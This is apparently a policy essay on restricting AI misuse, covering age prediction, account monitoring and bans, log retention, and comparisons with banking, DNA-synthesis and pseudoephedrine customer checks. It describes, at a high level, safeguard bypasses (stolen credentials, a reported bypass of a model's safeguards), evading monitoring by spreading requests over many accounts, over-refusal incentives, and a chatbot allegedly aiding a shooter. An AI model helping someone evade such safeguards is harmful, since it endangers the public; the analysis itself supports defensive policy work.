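Adults object to age prediction because it can block uses they are entitled to. OpenAI says, for example, that the model should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. A novelist wrongly placed in teen mode may have to send a selfie to keep getting help with violent scenes. Even correctly classified users lose some privacy, since OpenAI analyses their habits to estimate their age. Character.AI's users have also complained about its "invasive age verification", 404 Media reported in 2026.

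Child-safety groups object that the same system misses too many children. In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026), experts say OpenAI must prove it can be trusted before products like this get the benefit of the doubt. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until its protections work.

That demand has the same weakness as Character.AI's ban. The Institute found that teenagers who register as adults can stay in the adult version. An adults-only rule that relied on the same prediction system would leave them there, and some teenagers who now give their true age would start lying and lose the protections they have. To enforce the rule properly, OpenAI would have to require much stronger age checks, which would burden hundreds of millions of adults. That might be justified if chatbots seriously harm many teenagers,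 but evidence of how much harm they cause is still limited.

Some protections don't require this choice, because they take very little away from adults. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that the teen version proves OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. This argument goes too far when applied to violent fiction, which many adults want for good reasons. It is much more convincing for the rule that ChatGPT should not imply it has feelings for a teenager or encourage emotional dependence. Few adults would lose anything valuable if the same rule applied to them, and lonely adults could gain a lot.

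The case for improving the default answer for all users is strongest for distress. A careful answer to someone who may be suicidal is also a decent answer to someone having a bad week, so OpenAI didn't need to identify anyone's age or diagnosis before improving GPT-5. Failing to identify a vulnerable user also does less harm when the default answer is good.

Some help still has to depend on the user. A parental alert needs a parent to receive it, and the experiment in *Safe for Whom?* found that the same advice can be safe for one user and unsafe for a more vulnerable one. Developers can partly address this by having the model ask a question before it answers. For example, someone who wants to lose weight quickly may need different advice if they have had an eating disorder, and ChatGPT could ask about that without knowing their age.

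## Does monitoring and punishing misuse work?

A careful default answer can help someone in distress, but it won't stop a user who wants to hurt other people. A developer could leave a capability open to everyone, watch for misuse and punish the people responsible. Honest users would lose little, because they wouldn't have to apply for access or reword blocked questions. But some harm will happen before the developer acts, and the developer has to keep records of what people type.

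### From a flag to a penalty

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles users who may be planning violence. Developers deal with fraud, hacking and propaganda in much the same way. The full sequence has seven steps, though most cases end early:

1. The developer stores requests and answers, along with account details such as an email address.
2. Automated systems flag suspicious conversations. Anthropic also looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity and watches hacker forums for misuse that its systems may have missed.
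3. Trained reviewers read the flagged messages in context. They can dismiss the flag, act on it or ask for a deeper investigation.
4. The developer warns the user or closes the account, and looks for other accounts belonging to the same person. The user can appeal.
5. The developer tells other companies what it found, so that they can act against the same people.
6. If other people seem to be in danger, it contacts the police.
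7. It can sue the user.

Lawsuits against abusers seem to be rare, but they can do things a ban can't. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its AI services. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft later named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, so it may never collect damages.

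Most cases don't reach the police either. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts, plus 28 emergency requests. Losing the account is probably the only punishment for nearly everyone a developer catches.

Penalties on accounts can also harm honest users more than a single refusal does. *Cyber Safety* explains that people whose accounts triggered the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex could regain the model by joining OpenAI's verified-access programme. Until then, a programmer flagged by mistake could lose the stronger model even for harmless work. OpenAI planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases, although activity across a whole account is better evidence of misuse.

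### How much harm came before the bans?

In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the data had already been stolen.

OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking malware developer from ChatGPT while, in its judgment, the operation was still in its early stages (June 2025 report, quoted by CISO2CISO). Other companies removed the online repository that contained the malware. The removal probably mattered more than the ban, because the developer could have kept spreading the finished malware without ChatGPT.

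Scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, then pressed the men for large payments, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. OpenAI thinks they defrauded hundreds of people a month before it closed their accounts. Closing the accounts may have protected future victims, but it didn't return anyone's money.

In October 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts behind two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who was behind it. They also used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 for impact,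 the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention. The bans made it harder to produce more of this material, but readers had already seen some of it.

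In most of these cases, the developer acted after people had been harmed. Developers choose which cases to publish, though, and they can't publish the ones they miss. Their reports would be better evidence if they included the dates of the first misuse and the ban for every case.

### What went wrong before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI closed a ChatGPT user's account eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old shot her mother and half-brother dead at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

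OpenAI had identified the ChatGPT account of a school shooter in Canada in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The flagged messages described scenarios of gun violence and worried some employees, the Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided against it.

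At the time, OpenAI reported users only if there was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (AM 920 The Answer, *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*). OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had found no credible and imminent planning (O'Leary, 2026).

Survivors and victims' families dispute this. Their lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the attacker a credible threat and recommended calling the RCMP, but that the team in charge of public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations or politics played any part (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The families' lawyers also allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands" (The Standard, *Canada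 province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*).

The remedy depends on who is right. If OpenAI's reviewers applied the rule correctly, the rule was too narrow and the company could broaden it. If executives overruled the reviewers, a better rule might not have helped, and someone outside the company should have a say in these decisions.

The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. A later media report alleges that ChatGPT gave her advice about weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting (summarised in Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If the report is accurate, this probably happened on the second account, because OpenAI had already closed the first.

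#### How the referral rules changed

OpenAI now accepts that someone may be about to commit violence even if they haven't told ChatGPT the target, method and time. Mental health and behavioural experts help its staff assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the attacker's first account if it found the account today. The company also promised Canada a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

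Some of these changes may predate the shooting, since O'Leary wrote in February that work on the criteria had begun several months earlier. If they do, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, and might have reported this account in time. A developer that lowers its threshold for contacting the police should recheck its old cases.

In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but nobody can know what the police would have found eight months before the attack, or whether they could have acted on it.

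Outsiders still can't examine everything OpenAI knew. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to hand over information about its policies and the attacker's interactions with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a court to review the order.

### The cost of reporting the wrong person

A much lower threshold would send the police to many harmless people. Imagine that 100 of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million users are planning an attack, and that OpenAI correctly reports 80 of them. If it also wrongly reports one harmless user in every 100,000, the police will receive 80 useful reports and about 9,000 useless ones. They may then investigate each report less carefully, including the 80 useful ones.

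OpenAI's actual numbers are far smaller. It made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny notes that it gave no breakdown by outcome. Even if every referral was a mistake, OpenAI wrongly reported only about one user in four million. That rate is reassuring for ordinary users, but a threshold high enough to produce so few reports could also miss many dangerous people. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The report should include how many referrals led the police to a real threat.

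Two arrests show how hard that is to judge. OpenAI reported a former Goldman Sachs analyst to the FBI over threats to kill his ex-girlfriend, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026). He had described waiting for her in a gym car park and shooting her if she rejected him. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reports that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he owned no guns, although he had told ChatGPT he had bought several. The referral may have saved her life, or he might not have carried out the plan anyway.

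In the other case, Anthropic reported a woman in Florida who had allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. She wrote this on 26 September 2026, said the next day that she had a new gun, and faced a felony charge by 30 September. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she later said she used AI like a "diary". Four days is a very fast response if she was dangerous, but if she wasn't, she faces a serious criminal charge for something she wrote in a private conversation.

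Human reviewers also sometimes restore accounts that should stay suspended. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that it suspended her stalker's account, then restored it after a human review. The man was later arrested and charged with four felonies, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*.

Critics quoted by Futurism fear that armed police could make a mental health crisis worse. The article also raises the risk of *swatting*, in which someone makes threats in another person's name so that the police raid that person's home. A developer that reports a user should therefore tell the police how sure it is of who owns the account, and give them its evidence. If people think a chatbot could report them, they may also stop confiding in it, including some who would have taken its advice to get help.

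A developer has options other than closing an account or calling the police. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might pause the account if this keeps happening. It is also working on a way to tell parents when it pauses a teenager's account. A pause is easy to reverse, so OpenAI can use it on weaker evidence. But someone who is locked out may move to another chatbot, where OpenAI can't see the warning signs.

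### When can a penalty deter misuse?

Most people avoid a crime if the penalty, multiplied by their chance of getting caught, outweighs what they expect to gain. For a chatbot user, the penalty is usually the cost of replacing an account. A spammer might pay $5 for an account and earn $50 a day with it. If the developer takes three days to ban the account, the spammer makes $145 in profit and buys another. If the ban takes two hours, the spammer earns about $4, which is less than the price of the account. Faster detection can therefore deter the spammer even if the penalty stays the same.

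A penalty works best if the developer can identify the user, the harm is small or reversible, and detection is fast.

| | Employee misusing a work account | Spammer with disposable accounts | Person planning a mass shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer identify them? | Usually, through the employer | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Often, at least in part | Mostly | No |
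| What does a ban cost them? | Perhaps their job | A few dollars | Almost nothing |

Punishment can't deter someone who expects to die in an attack. It also does little to deter government-backed groups, because their own governments won't arrest them. If someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, even a guaranteed life sentence would come too late for the victims. For harms of that size, the developer has to prevent the first misuse.

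Monitoring can prevent harm even if it deters no one, provided the AI company interrupts the work in time. The malware developer that OpenAI caught in 2025 had signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation and then abandoned it. Banning those accounts was little punishment, but finding them allowed other companies to remove the malware.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI models in use. Fifteen use technology that major providers already have in production. Ansari concludes that they are ready only for use against people with low to medium capabilities, and only if the company running the model cooperates. More capable adversaries can, for example, spread their requests over many accounts. Monitoring is therefore more likely to stop a careless fraudster than a foreign intelligence service, although the intelligence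 service could do much more damage.

### Do bans stop people from coming back?

No published study appears to measure whether an AI developer's warnings or bans reduce repeat misuse, and the known cases aren't encouraging. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "recidivism" by a probably Russian influence operation that the company had disrupted before. After the ban, the operators used ChatGPT again to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

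OpenAI has also kept finding new Russian operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026), published in February, describes bans on accounts linked to the propaganda network Rybar. In August, OpenAI banned accounts that promoted a fake think tank supposedly based in Israel (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*). The October bans followed less than two months later. Different people may have run each operation, so these cases don't show that banned users returned. But the earlier bans clearly didn't deter everyone else.

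Social media provides better evidence. *Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) tested warnings to Twitter users that hateful language could get them suspended. The warnings reduced such language for about a week. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examined Reddit's closure of two hateful forums. Many members left Reddit, and those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech.

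These results suggest that warnings and closures can change the behaviour of people who want to stay on a platform. They may work less well for chatbots, because a new chatbot account is almost as useful as the old one, whereas someone banned from a social network loses followers and a reputation. Verification could make bans more effective, because a security professional who loses verified access can't regain it by signing up with a new email address.

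Developers could test whether warnings reduce misuse by sending them to a random half of the users who commit minor violations, then comparing how often each group breaks the rules over the next three months. They would also have to search for replacement accounts, because a user who had switched accounts would look reformed.

### Can a developer monitor misuse without keeping the data?

Investigators need records, so accountability conflicts with zero data retention. The developer can still check each exchange as it happens and block a dangerous answer, but it can't later connect a series of requests that each looked harmless or show the police what a suspect typed.

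Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for the company's 30-day retention rule, and adds that stolen credentials are hard to spot without a record of normal use. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Many customers found this hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. Banks and law firms hold information that only certain people may see, and they would have to update contracts and notify clients before another company could store it. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to avoid this problem. It announced the system in September 2026 and planned to make it widely available that autumn.

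The system lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any warnings directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Customers can choose these features separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but the cloud provider charges for storage.

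OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar, with one important difference. OpenAI itself receives a limited warning without seeing the text (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

| Arrangement | Who holds the logs? | Who learns about a suspicious pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Zero data retention | Nobody at the developer | Nobody at the developer |
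| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI with the customer's keys | OpenAI, without the text |

Anthropic's system is well suited to detecting the use of stolen credentials. In the case from its September threat report, an attacker used a company's stolen key for about three weeks. With an automatic warning, and someone to read it, the company could have cancelled the key much sooner. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank already has staff doing this around the clock, but a small company may not.

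If the customer is the attacker, sending it the warning reveals that the monitoring has detected something. OpenAI's system avoids this weakness, but OpenAI may have to decide, without reading what a customer's users wrote, whether to cut that customer off, unless the customer lets an independent investigator read the logs.

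## Have customer checks reduced misuse in other fields?

No published study appears to have given similar groups of AI users different access rules and compared how much misuse followed. Banks, DNA suppliers and pharmacies have checked customers for much longer than AI companies have, and researchers have tested some of those checks. Most of the tested checks stopped less misuse than governments had hoped, often because people went to another supplier or bought in someone else's name. The clearest success was a Mississippi law that required a prescription for some common cold medicines.

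### Do banks look harder at risky customers?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in banking, and countries write them into law. A bank has to find out who its customer is and, if the customer is a company, which person really owns it. It should also examine risky customers more closely and turn some of them away.

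In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested whether banks do this. They set up real companies in countries with different reputations, including New Zealand, Bangladesh and the British Virgin Islands. They then sent about 5,000 banks more than 15,000 emails asking to open an account, and chose at random which company each email came from.

Banks barely distinguished between the harmless-looking companies and the suspicious ones. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), a draft of the same study, reports that more banks refused or didn't reply when a company had ties to Pakistan, which the researchers used to signal a risk of terrorist financing, or when the owner insisted on secrecy. But banks seemed to accept or reject these customers rather than check them more thoroughly. Banks' responses didn't differ significantly between companies reporting $500,000 in business and those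 reporting $30 million, so banks weren't simply ignoring risk to earn larger fees. The researchers think bank staff follow standard procedures that leave little room to judge each customer.

Only 22.7% of the emails got a reply, although about three-quarters of the banks had also ignored a harmless question beforehand. The abstract published with the study's *Replication Data* is slightly more favorable to the banks than the draft, describing them as "moderately responsive to risk" but the effects as small. Reviewers at an AI company could likewise fall into admitting everyone who submits the right documents, in which case a stricter tier would only require more documents.

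Authorities intercept very little criminal money. interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site, reports a UN estimate of 0.2% worldwide and a Europol estimate of 1.1% for Europe. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) cites a survey that puts the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules at $200 billion to $400 billion a year. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports a UN estimate that $800 billion to $2 trillion is laundered each year. Even at $2 trillion, 0.2% is $4 billion, so compliance would cost at least 50 times as much as authorities intercept.

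That comparison leaves out any crime the rules deter and whatever criminals spend to evade them. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, say the system "seems far from effective" but acknowledge that its effect is hard to measure.

Fracassi and colleagues tested whether anti-money-laundering rules reduce crime itself. FATF sets the order of its country evaluations years ahead, and countries tighten their rules mostly during the evaluation period, so the researchers compared countries under evaluation with similar countries that were not. The evaluated countries detected 31% more money-laundering cases, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud didn't measurably change over the next four years. The rules may still prevent some crime, because crime data are poor and criminals may have moved their money to countries with weaker rules. But the result is a reason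 to be careful with AI companies' ban counts, which can also rise without any fall in harm.

Customer checks also harm some lawful customers. Cross-border trade fell by 3.7% in the evaluated countries, although foreign investment rose by 8.1%. Some people also lose their bank accounts. Anthony (2025), an analyst at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, told the European Parliament that a bank may give customers 30 days to leave and little or no explanation. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that US law forbids banks from telling customers about a suspicion report filed on them, even though such a report can lead to closure. In a survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells identity checks, many financial institutions said they had turned away significant numbers of potential customers because of KYC processes. The survey's main findings don't show how many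 of those people were honest.

The rules can also favour big companies. *Weight of Compliance* (2026) finds evidence that enforcement shifts activity towards large banks. Mandatory customer checks could similarly favour large AI developers, which can spread the cost over more users.

### Who can buy pieces of a dangerous virus?

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialist suppliers. US law restricts DNA that could produce certain dangerous viruses, but not fragments of it. Many suppliers voluntarily compare orders with the DNA of known pathogens. US guidance has also advised them to contact a customer's institution about a worrying order to confirm that the research is legitimate.

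Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested these checks, with law enforcement's knowledge, in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*. They ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. The customer was a made-up person with no publications in molecular biology, and the delivery address was the office of a nonprofit without a laboratory.

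Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped fragments of the influenza virus. Only one asked for proof of authorisation, and that was because it had detected a different danger, the toxin ricin. It sent the influenza fragments without comment. The orders were legal, and the team didn't make the virus, which would have taken further skill.

The researchers had disguised the orders, but screening that followed the US guidance should still have caught them. Several weeks after law enforcement was due to warn the suppliers, the researchers sent undisguised orders to eight US companies outside the main industry consortium. All eight shipped the orders without checking who the customer was.

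Better detection wouldn't have been enough. Several consortium members said they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because they were legal. Some added that they would lose customers to less careful rivals if they asked for authorisation. They also couldn't know what the same customer had ordered elsewhere.

France provides some evidence that a legal duty helps. In 2024, the French government publicised a rule covering some DNA fragments. Suppliers serving French researchers had previously turned down screening tools, even free ones, but after the announcement they became much more likely to adopt them. Edison and colleagues don't say how many suppliers changed, so the size of the effect is unclear.

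US rules still had the same gap in 2026. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review published that April, notes that the main US programme for dangerous pathogens covers whole genomes but not shorter sequences of concern. A 2024 US framework required federally funded buyers to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers, according to Eurofins Genomics' *US framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening compliance*. But such a requirement doesn't cover privately funded purchases.

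DNA synthesis closely resembles the use of AI in biology, because a dangerous order can look like ordinary research. The experiment measured whether someone could get the material, but not whether anyone has misused it. It also had no comparison group of obviously legitimate customers. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a follow-up, planned for 2024 and 2025, with different kinds of customers, which could show whether suppliers treat a suspicious stranger differently from a university.

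### What worked against methamphetamine labs?

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, is also the main ingredient in the methamphetamine that people make in small US labs. These labs can explode and contaminate homes. In 2004, police reported a record of more than 24,000 lab incidents, including dump sites and seized equipment, according to *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. States then tried different restrictions, so researchers could compare the results.

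| Rule | Who can buy | Effect on labs |
|---|---|---|
| Sales restrictions, such as purchase limits and ID checks | Anyone, up to a limit | 36% fewer labs under state rules, but the national count rose again after 2007 |
| Electronic tracking across pharmacies | Anyone, with an automatic block above the limit | No lasting fall in the three states that used it longest |
| Prescription only | Anyone with a doctor's approval | 77% fewer small labs in Mississippi |

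The 36% estimate comes from *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014), which used differences in when states introduced their rules. The later rise was mainly due to a new way of making small batches and to *smurfing*, in which a producer recruits people to buy the legal amount at several shops. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100.

Electronic tracking was supposed to enforce the limits better. In 2011, the shared system blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states and allowed 15.5 million. But it could only block purchases made under a name that had already reached the limit. One group in Tennessee used more than 70 false IDs over nine months, and the system blocked just one of its purchases. Between 2007 and 2011, lab incidents rose from 603 to 2,326 in Tennessee and from 310 to 1,758 in Kentucky.

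Blocking purchases over the limit also made suspects harder to identify, according to officers in Indiana and Tennessee. Some states' earlier systems had recorded illegal purchases without stopping them, which gave officers a reason to seek a search warrant. An AI developer faces a similar tradeoff when it blocks a suspicious request, because the user may go elsewhere before revealing what they want.

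#### Mississippi's prescription rule

*Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production...* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2015) measured the law's effect by comparing the state with a "synthetic Mississippi", a weighted average of other places that resembled it before the law took effect in July 2010. Over the next two years, police seized 766 small labs in Mississippi, compared with 3,403 in the synthetic version. When the researchers repeated the calculation for other states, none showed as large a drop.

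Kentucky and Tennessee, which already tracked purchases electronically, made up about half of the synthetic state, so the study partly compares a prescription rule with an ID check. The prescription rule works like an access tier in which a doctor verifies buyers. Tracking is closer to a rate limit, since everyone has the same allowance and the ID check only stops people from exceeding it.

Requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine made it much harder for meth producers to buy it under false pretences or through other people. Police in Mississippi and Oregon, the two prescription-only states, told GAO they knew of no labs supplied through forged or improper prescriptions. Producers instead crossed state lines to buy it. Tracking systems in neighbouring states recorded more than 172,000 purchases with Mississippi IDs, although some of those buyers were probably treating a cold. In 2012,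 Alabama began requiring prescriptions from residents of prescription-only states.

The law inconvenienced many ordinary buyers. Excluding Walmart, annual sales and prescriptions in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. If sales stayed that low, the law prevented roughly 1.1 million purchases over two years, or about 420 for each lab it removed. Some of those purchases would have supplied labs, so honest buyers lost fewer. Preventing a lab that could burn down a block of flats seems worth several hundred people using another cold remedy.

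Requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine looks worse if many buyers have to pay for a doctor's appointment. An industry-funded study estimated that a prescription rule would cost Oklahoma $59 million a year, according to Pink Sheet's *Research Refutes Rx-Only Pseudoephedrine Requirements*. If the rule prevented 77% of the state's 1,006 meth lab incidents in 2011, it would cost about $76,000 per incident prevented. Cleaning up an average lab costs $2,500 to $10,000, so most of the benefit would have to come from preventing injuries, fires and harm to children.

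The evidence from Oregon is weaker. GAO estimated that the prescription rule was associated with a fall of more than 90% in the rate of lab incidents. But incidents had already fallen by nearly 63% before the rule, and they also fell by 76% to 94% in neighbouring states without one.

Even in Mississippi, the price of methamphetamine didn't measurably change, which suggests users could still get it easily. Mexican trafficking organisations supplied about 80% of the US market and had other sources of ingredients. The law probably prevented many explosions but not much drug use.

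Cutting off larger suppliers can have a wider effect. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Dobkin and Nicosia examined a 1995 government action against suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients. The drug's price tripled and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, but the effect was largely temporary. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed 37 controls on drug ingredients and judged 14 effective. The others targeted chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small operations, or failed because suppliers found new sources or routes.

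### What do customer checks need in order to work?

| Condition | Where it was missing | Where it helped |
|---|---|---|
| All suppliers take part | Careful DNA suppliers feared losing customers | A French legal duty increased screening |
| Few substitutes | Mexican methamphetamine was still available in Mississippi | The 1995 action cut off a major source of ingredients |
| Someone can trace purchases across suppliers | DNA companies couldn't see each other's orders | Pharmacies could block a buyer who had reached the limit elsewhere |
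| Credentials are hard to borrow | Producers recruited buyers and used false IDs | Producers rarely used prescriptions to supply labs |

Meeting one condition isn't enough. Pharmacies could trace purchases across much of the country, but this did little to reduce misuse while anyone could buy for someone else.

AI companies do badly on the first three conditions. Their verified-access programmes are voluntary, attackers can download open-weight models instead, and no shared system appears to track one person's requests across developers. Building such a system would be harder than in DNA synthesis, where a computer can compare an order with a list of known sequences. People can word a dangerous question in many ways, and developers would have to share information about private conversations.

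Borrowed credentials may also be more dangerous in AI. The Tennessee group needed dozens of IDs because each one had a small allowance. A criminal who takes over one verified AI account can use it for thousands of requests, unless the developer limits its use or notices a change in behaviour. Verified tiers should therefore have usage limits that fit the approved work, even for people the developer trusts.

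### Where does the comparison break down?

An AI developer can often see both the sale and the use of its product, because the work takes place on its own servers, whereas a pharmacist sees only the sale. If a verified security tester starts attacking a hospital that isn't a client, the developer may be able to stop the attack partway through, while a DNA supplier can't take back a fragment it has already shipped.

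Banks are more like AI developers, because they can monitor an account after opening it. But a bank sees amounts, names and dates and has to guess what a payment was for, whereas an AI developer can read the code a customer asks the model to write. Customer checks may therefore work better when a developer combines them with monitoring than the poor results in banking and pharmacies suggest.

This advantage disappears when a developer releases a model's weights, and it shrinks under zero data retention or when the dangerous step happens outside the product. A developer may see a user ask an ordinary question about virology but not what the user does in a laboratory a month later, in which case it knows little more than the DNA supplier did.

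AI companies could test their own checks by copying the experiments on banks and DNA suppliers. Independent researchers could submit applications that differ only in the applicant's country, employer or evidence of past work, then compare which are approved and which prompt more questions. The researchers would need the company's consent, and the company shouldn't tell its reviewers which applications are tests. No one appears to have run such an experiment on OpenAI's or Anthropic's verified-access programmes.

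## How do incidents and regulators change the restrictions?

Suppose an AI company wrongly refuses 10,000 harmless questions and answers one question from a man who then shuts down a hospital's computers. Most of the refused users reword the question or try another product, and the company may never hear from them. The attack can bring headlines, lawsuits and a government order. Developers therefore have a reason to restrict more than is good for users as a whole. Competition gives them a reason to restrict less, because people who keep getting refusals can move to a rival.

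In January 2026, regulators in several countries acted against Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because it had too few safeguards. In June, the US government forced another model off the market, even though it was heavily restricted, after Amazon reported a way around its safeguards.

### Do developers restrict too much or too little?

The threshold for blocking a request, B ÷ (B + H), includes the benefits and harms to everyone, but a company may count mainly its own. If a harmless answer is worth $1 to the user and a harmful one does $1,000 of damage, the best threshold for everyone together is about 0.1%. But suppose a harmful answer costs the company only $100 on average, because most victims never trace the damage to its product. The company's own threshold then depends on how much money it loses from a wrongful refusal.

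| Cost to the company of a wrongful refusal | Company's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent, because most users just reword the question | 0.01% | Too strict |
| 10 cents | 0.1% | About right |
| 50 cents, because many users switch to a rival | 0.5% | Too lax |

The numbers are made up, but we can use them to guess where each mistake is likely. Chat logs can tie a suicide or a shooting to one product, so developers have a strong reason to be strict about both. Fear of incidents does little to prevent harms like fraud and emotional dependence. A pensioner who loses their savings to a fraudulent email will probably never learn whether a chatbot wrote it, and emotional dependence may produce no incident even if it affects millions of people.

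It may also be too weak for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, and a pandemic could do more damage than that. Yet Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, so its leaders seem to consider harms beyond those the company would have to pay for.

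*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, argues that companies too often put profits before public safety. It recommends that the government define hazard levels for AI models, much as it does for nuclear facilities, and that independent examiners check the safeguards for each level.

Companies sometimes hear about wrongful refusals. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that many users had called the model's safeguards too broad. AI researchers had already gotten the company to drop its hidden restriction on their work, which took them a day. But they are well-connected customers, and a student with one blocked question doesn't have their influence.

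### How one report took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on a call about something else with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials.

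The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and didn't explain the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

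The government had ordered a form of differentiated access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access, including American programmers whom the order allowed to use the models.

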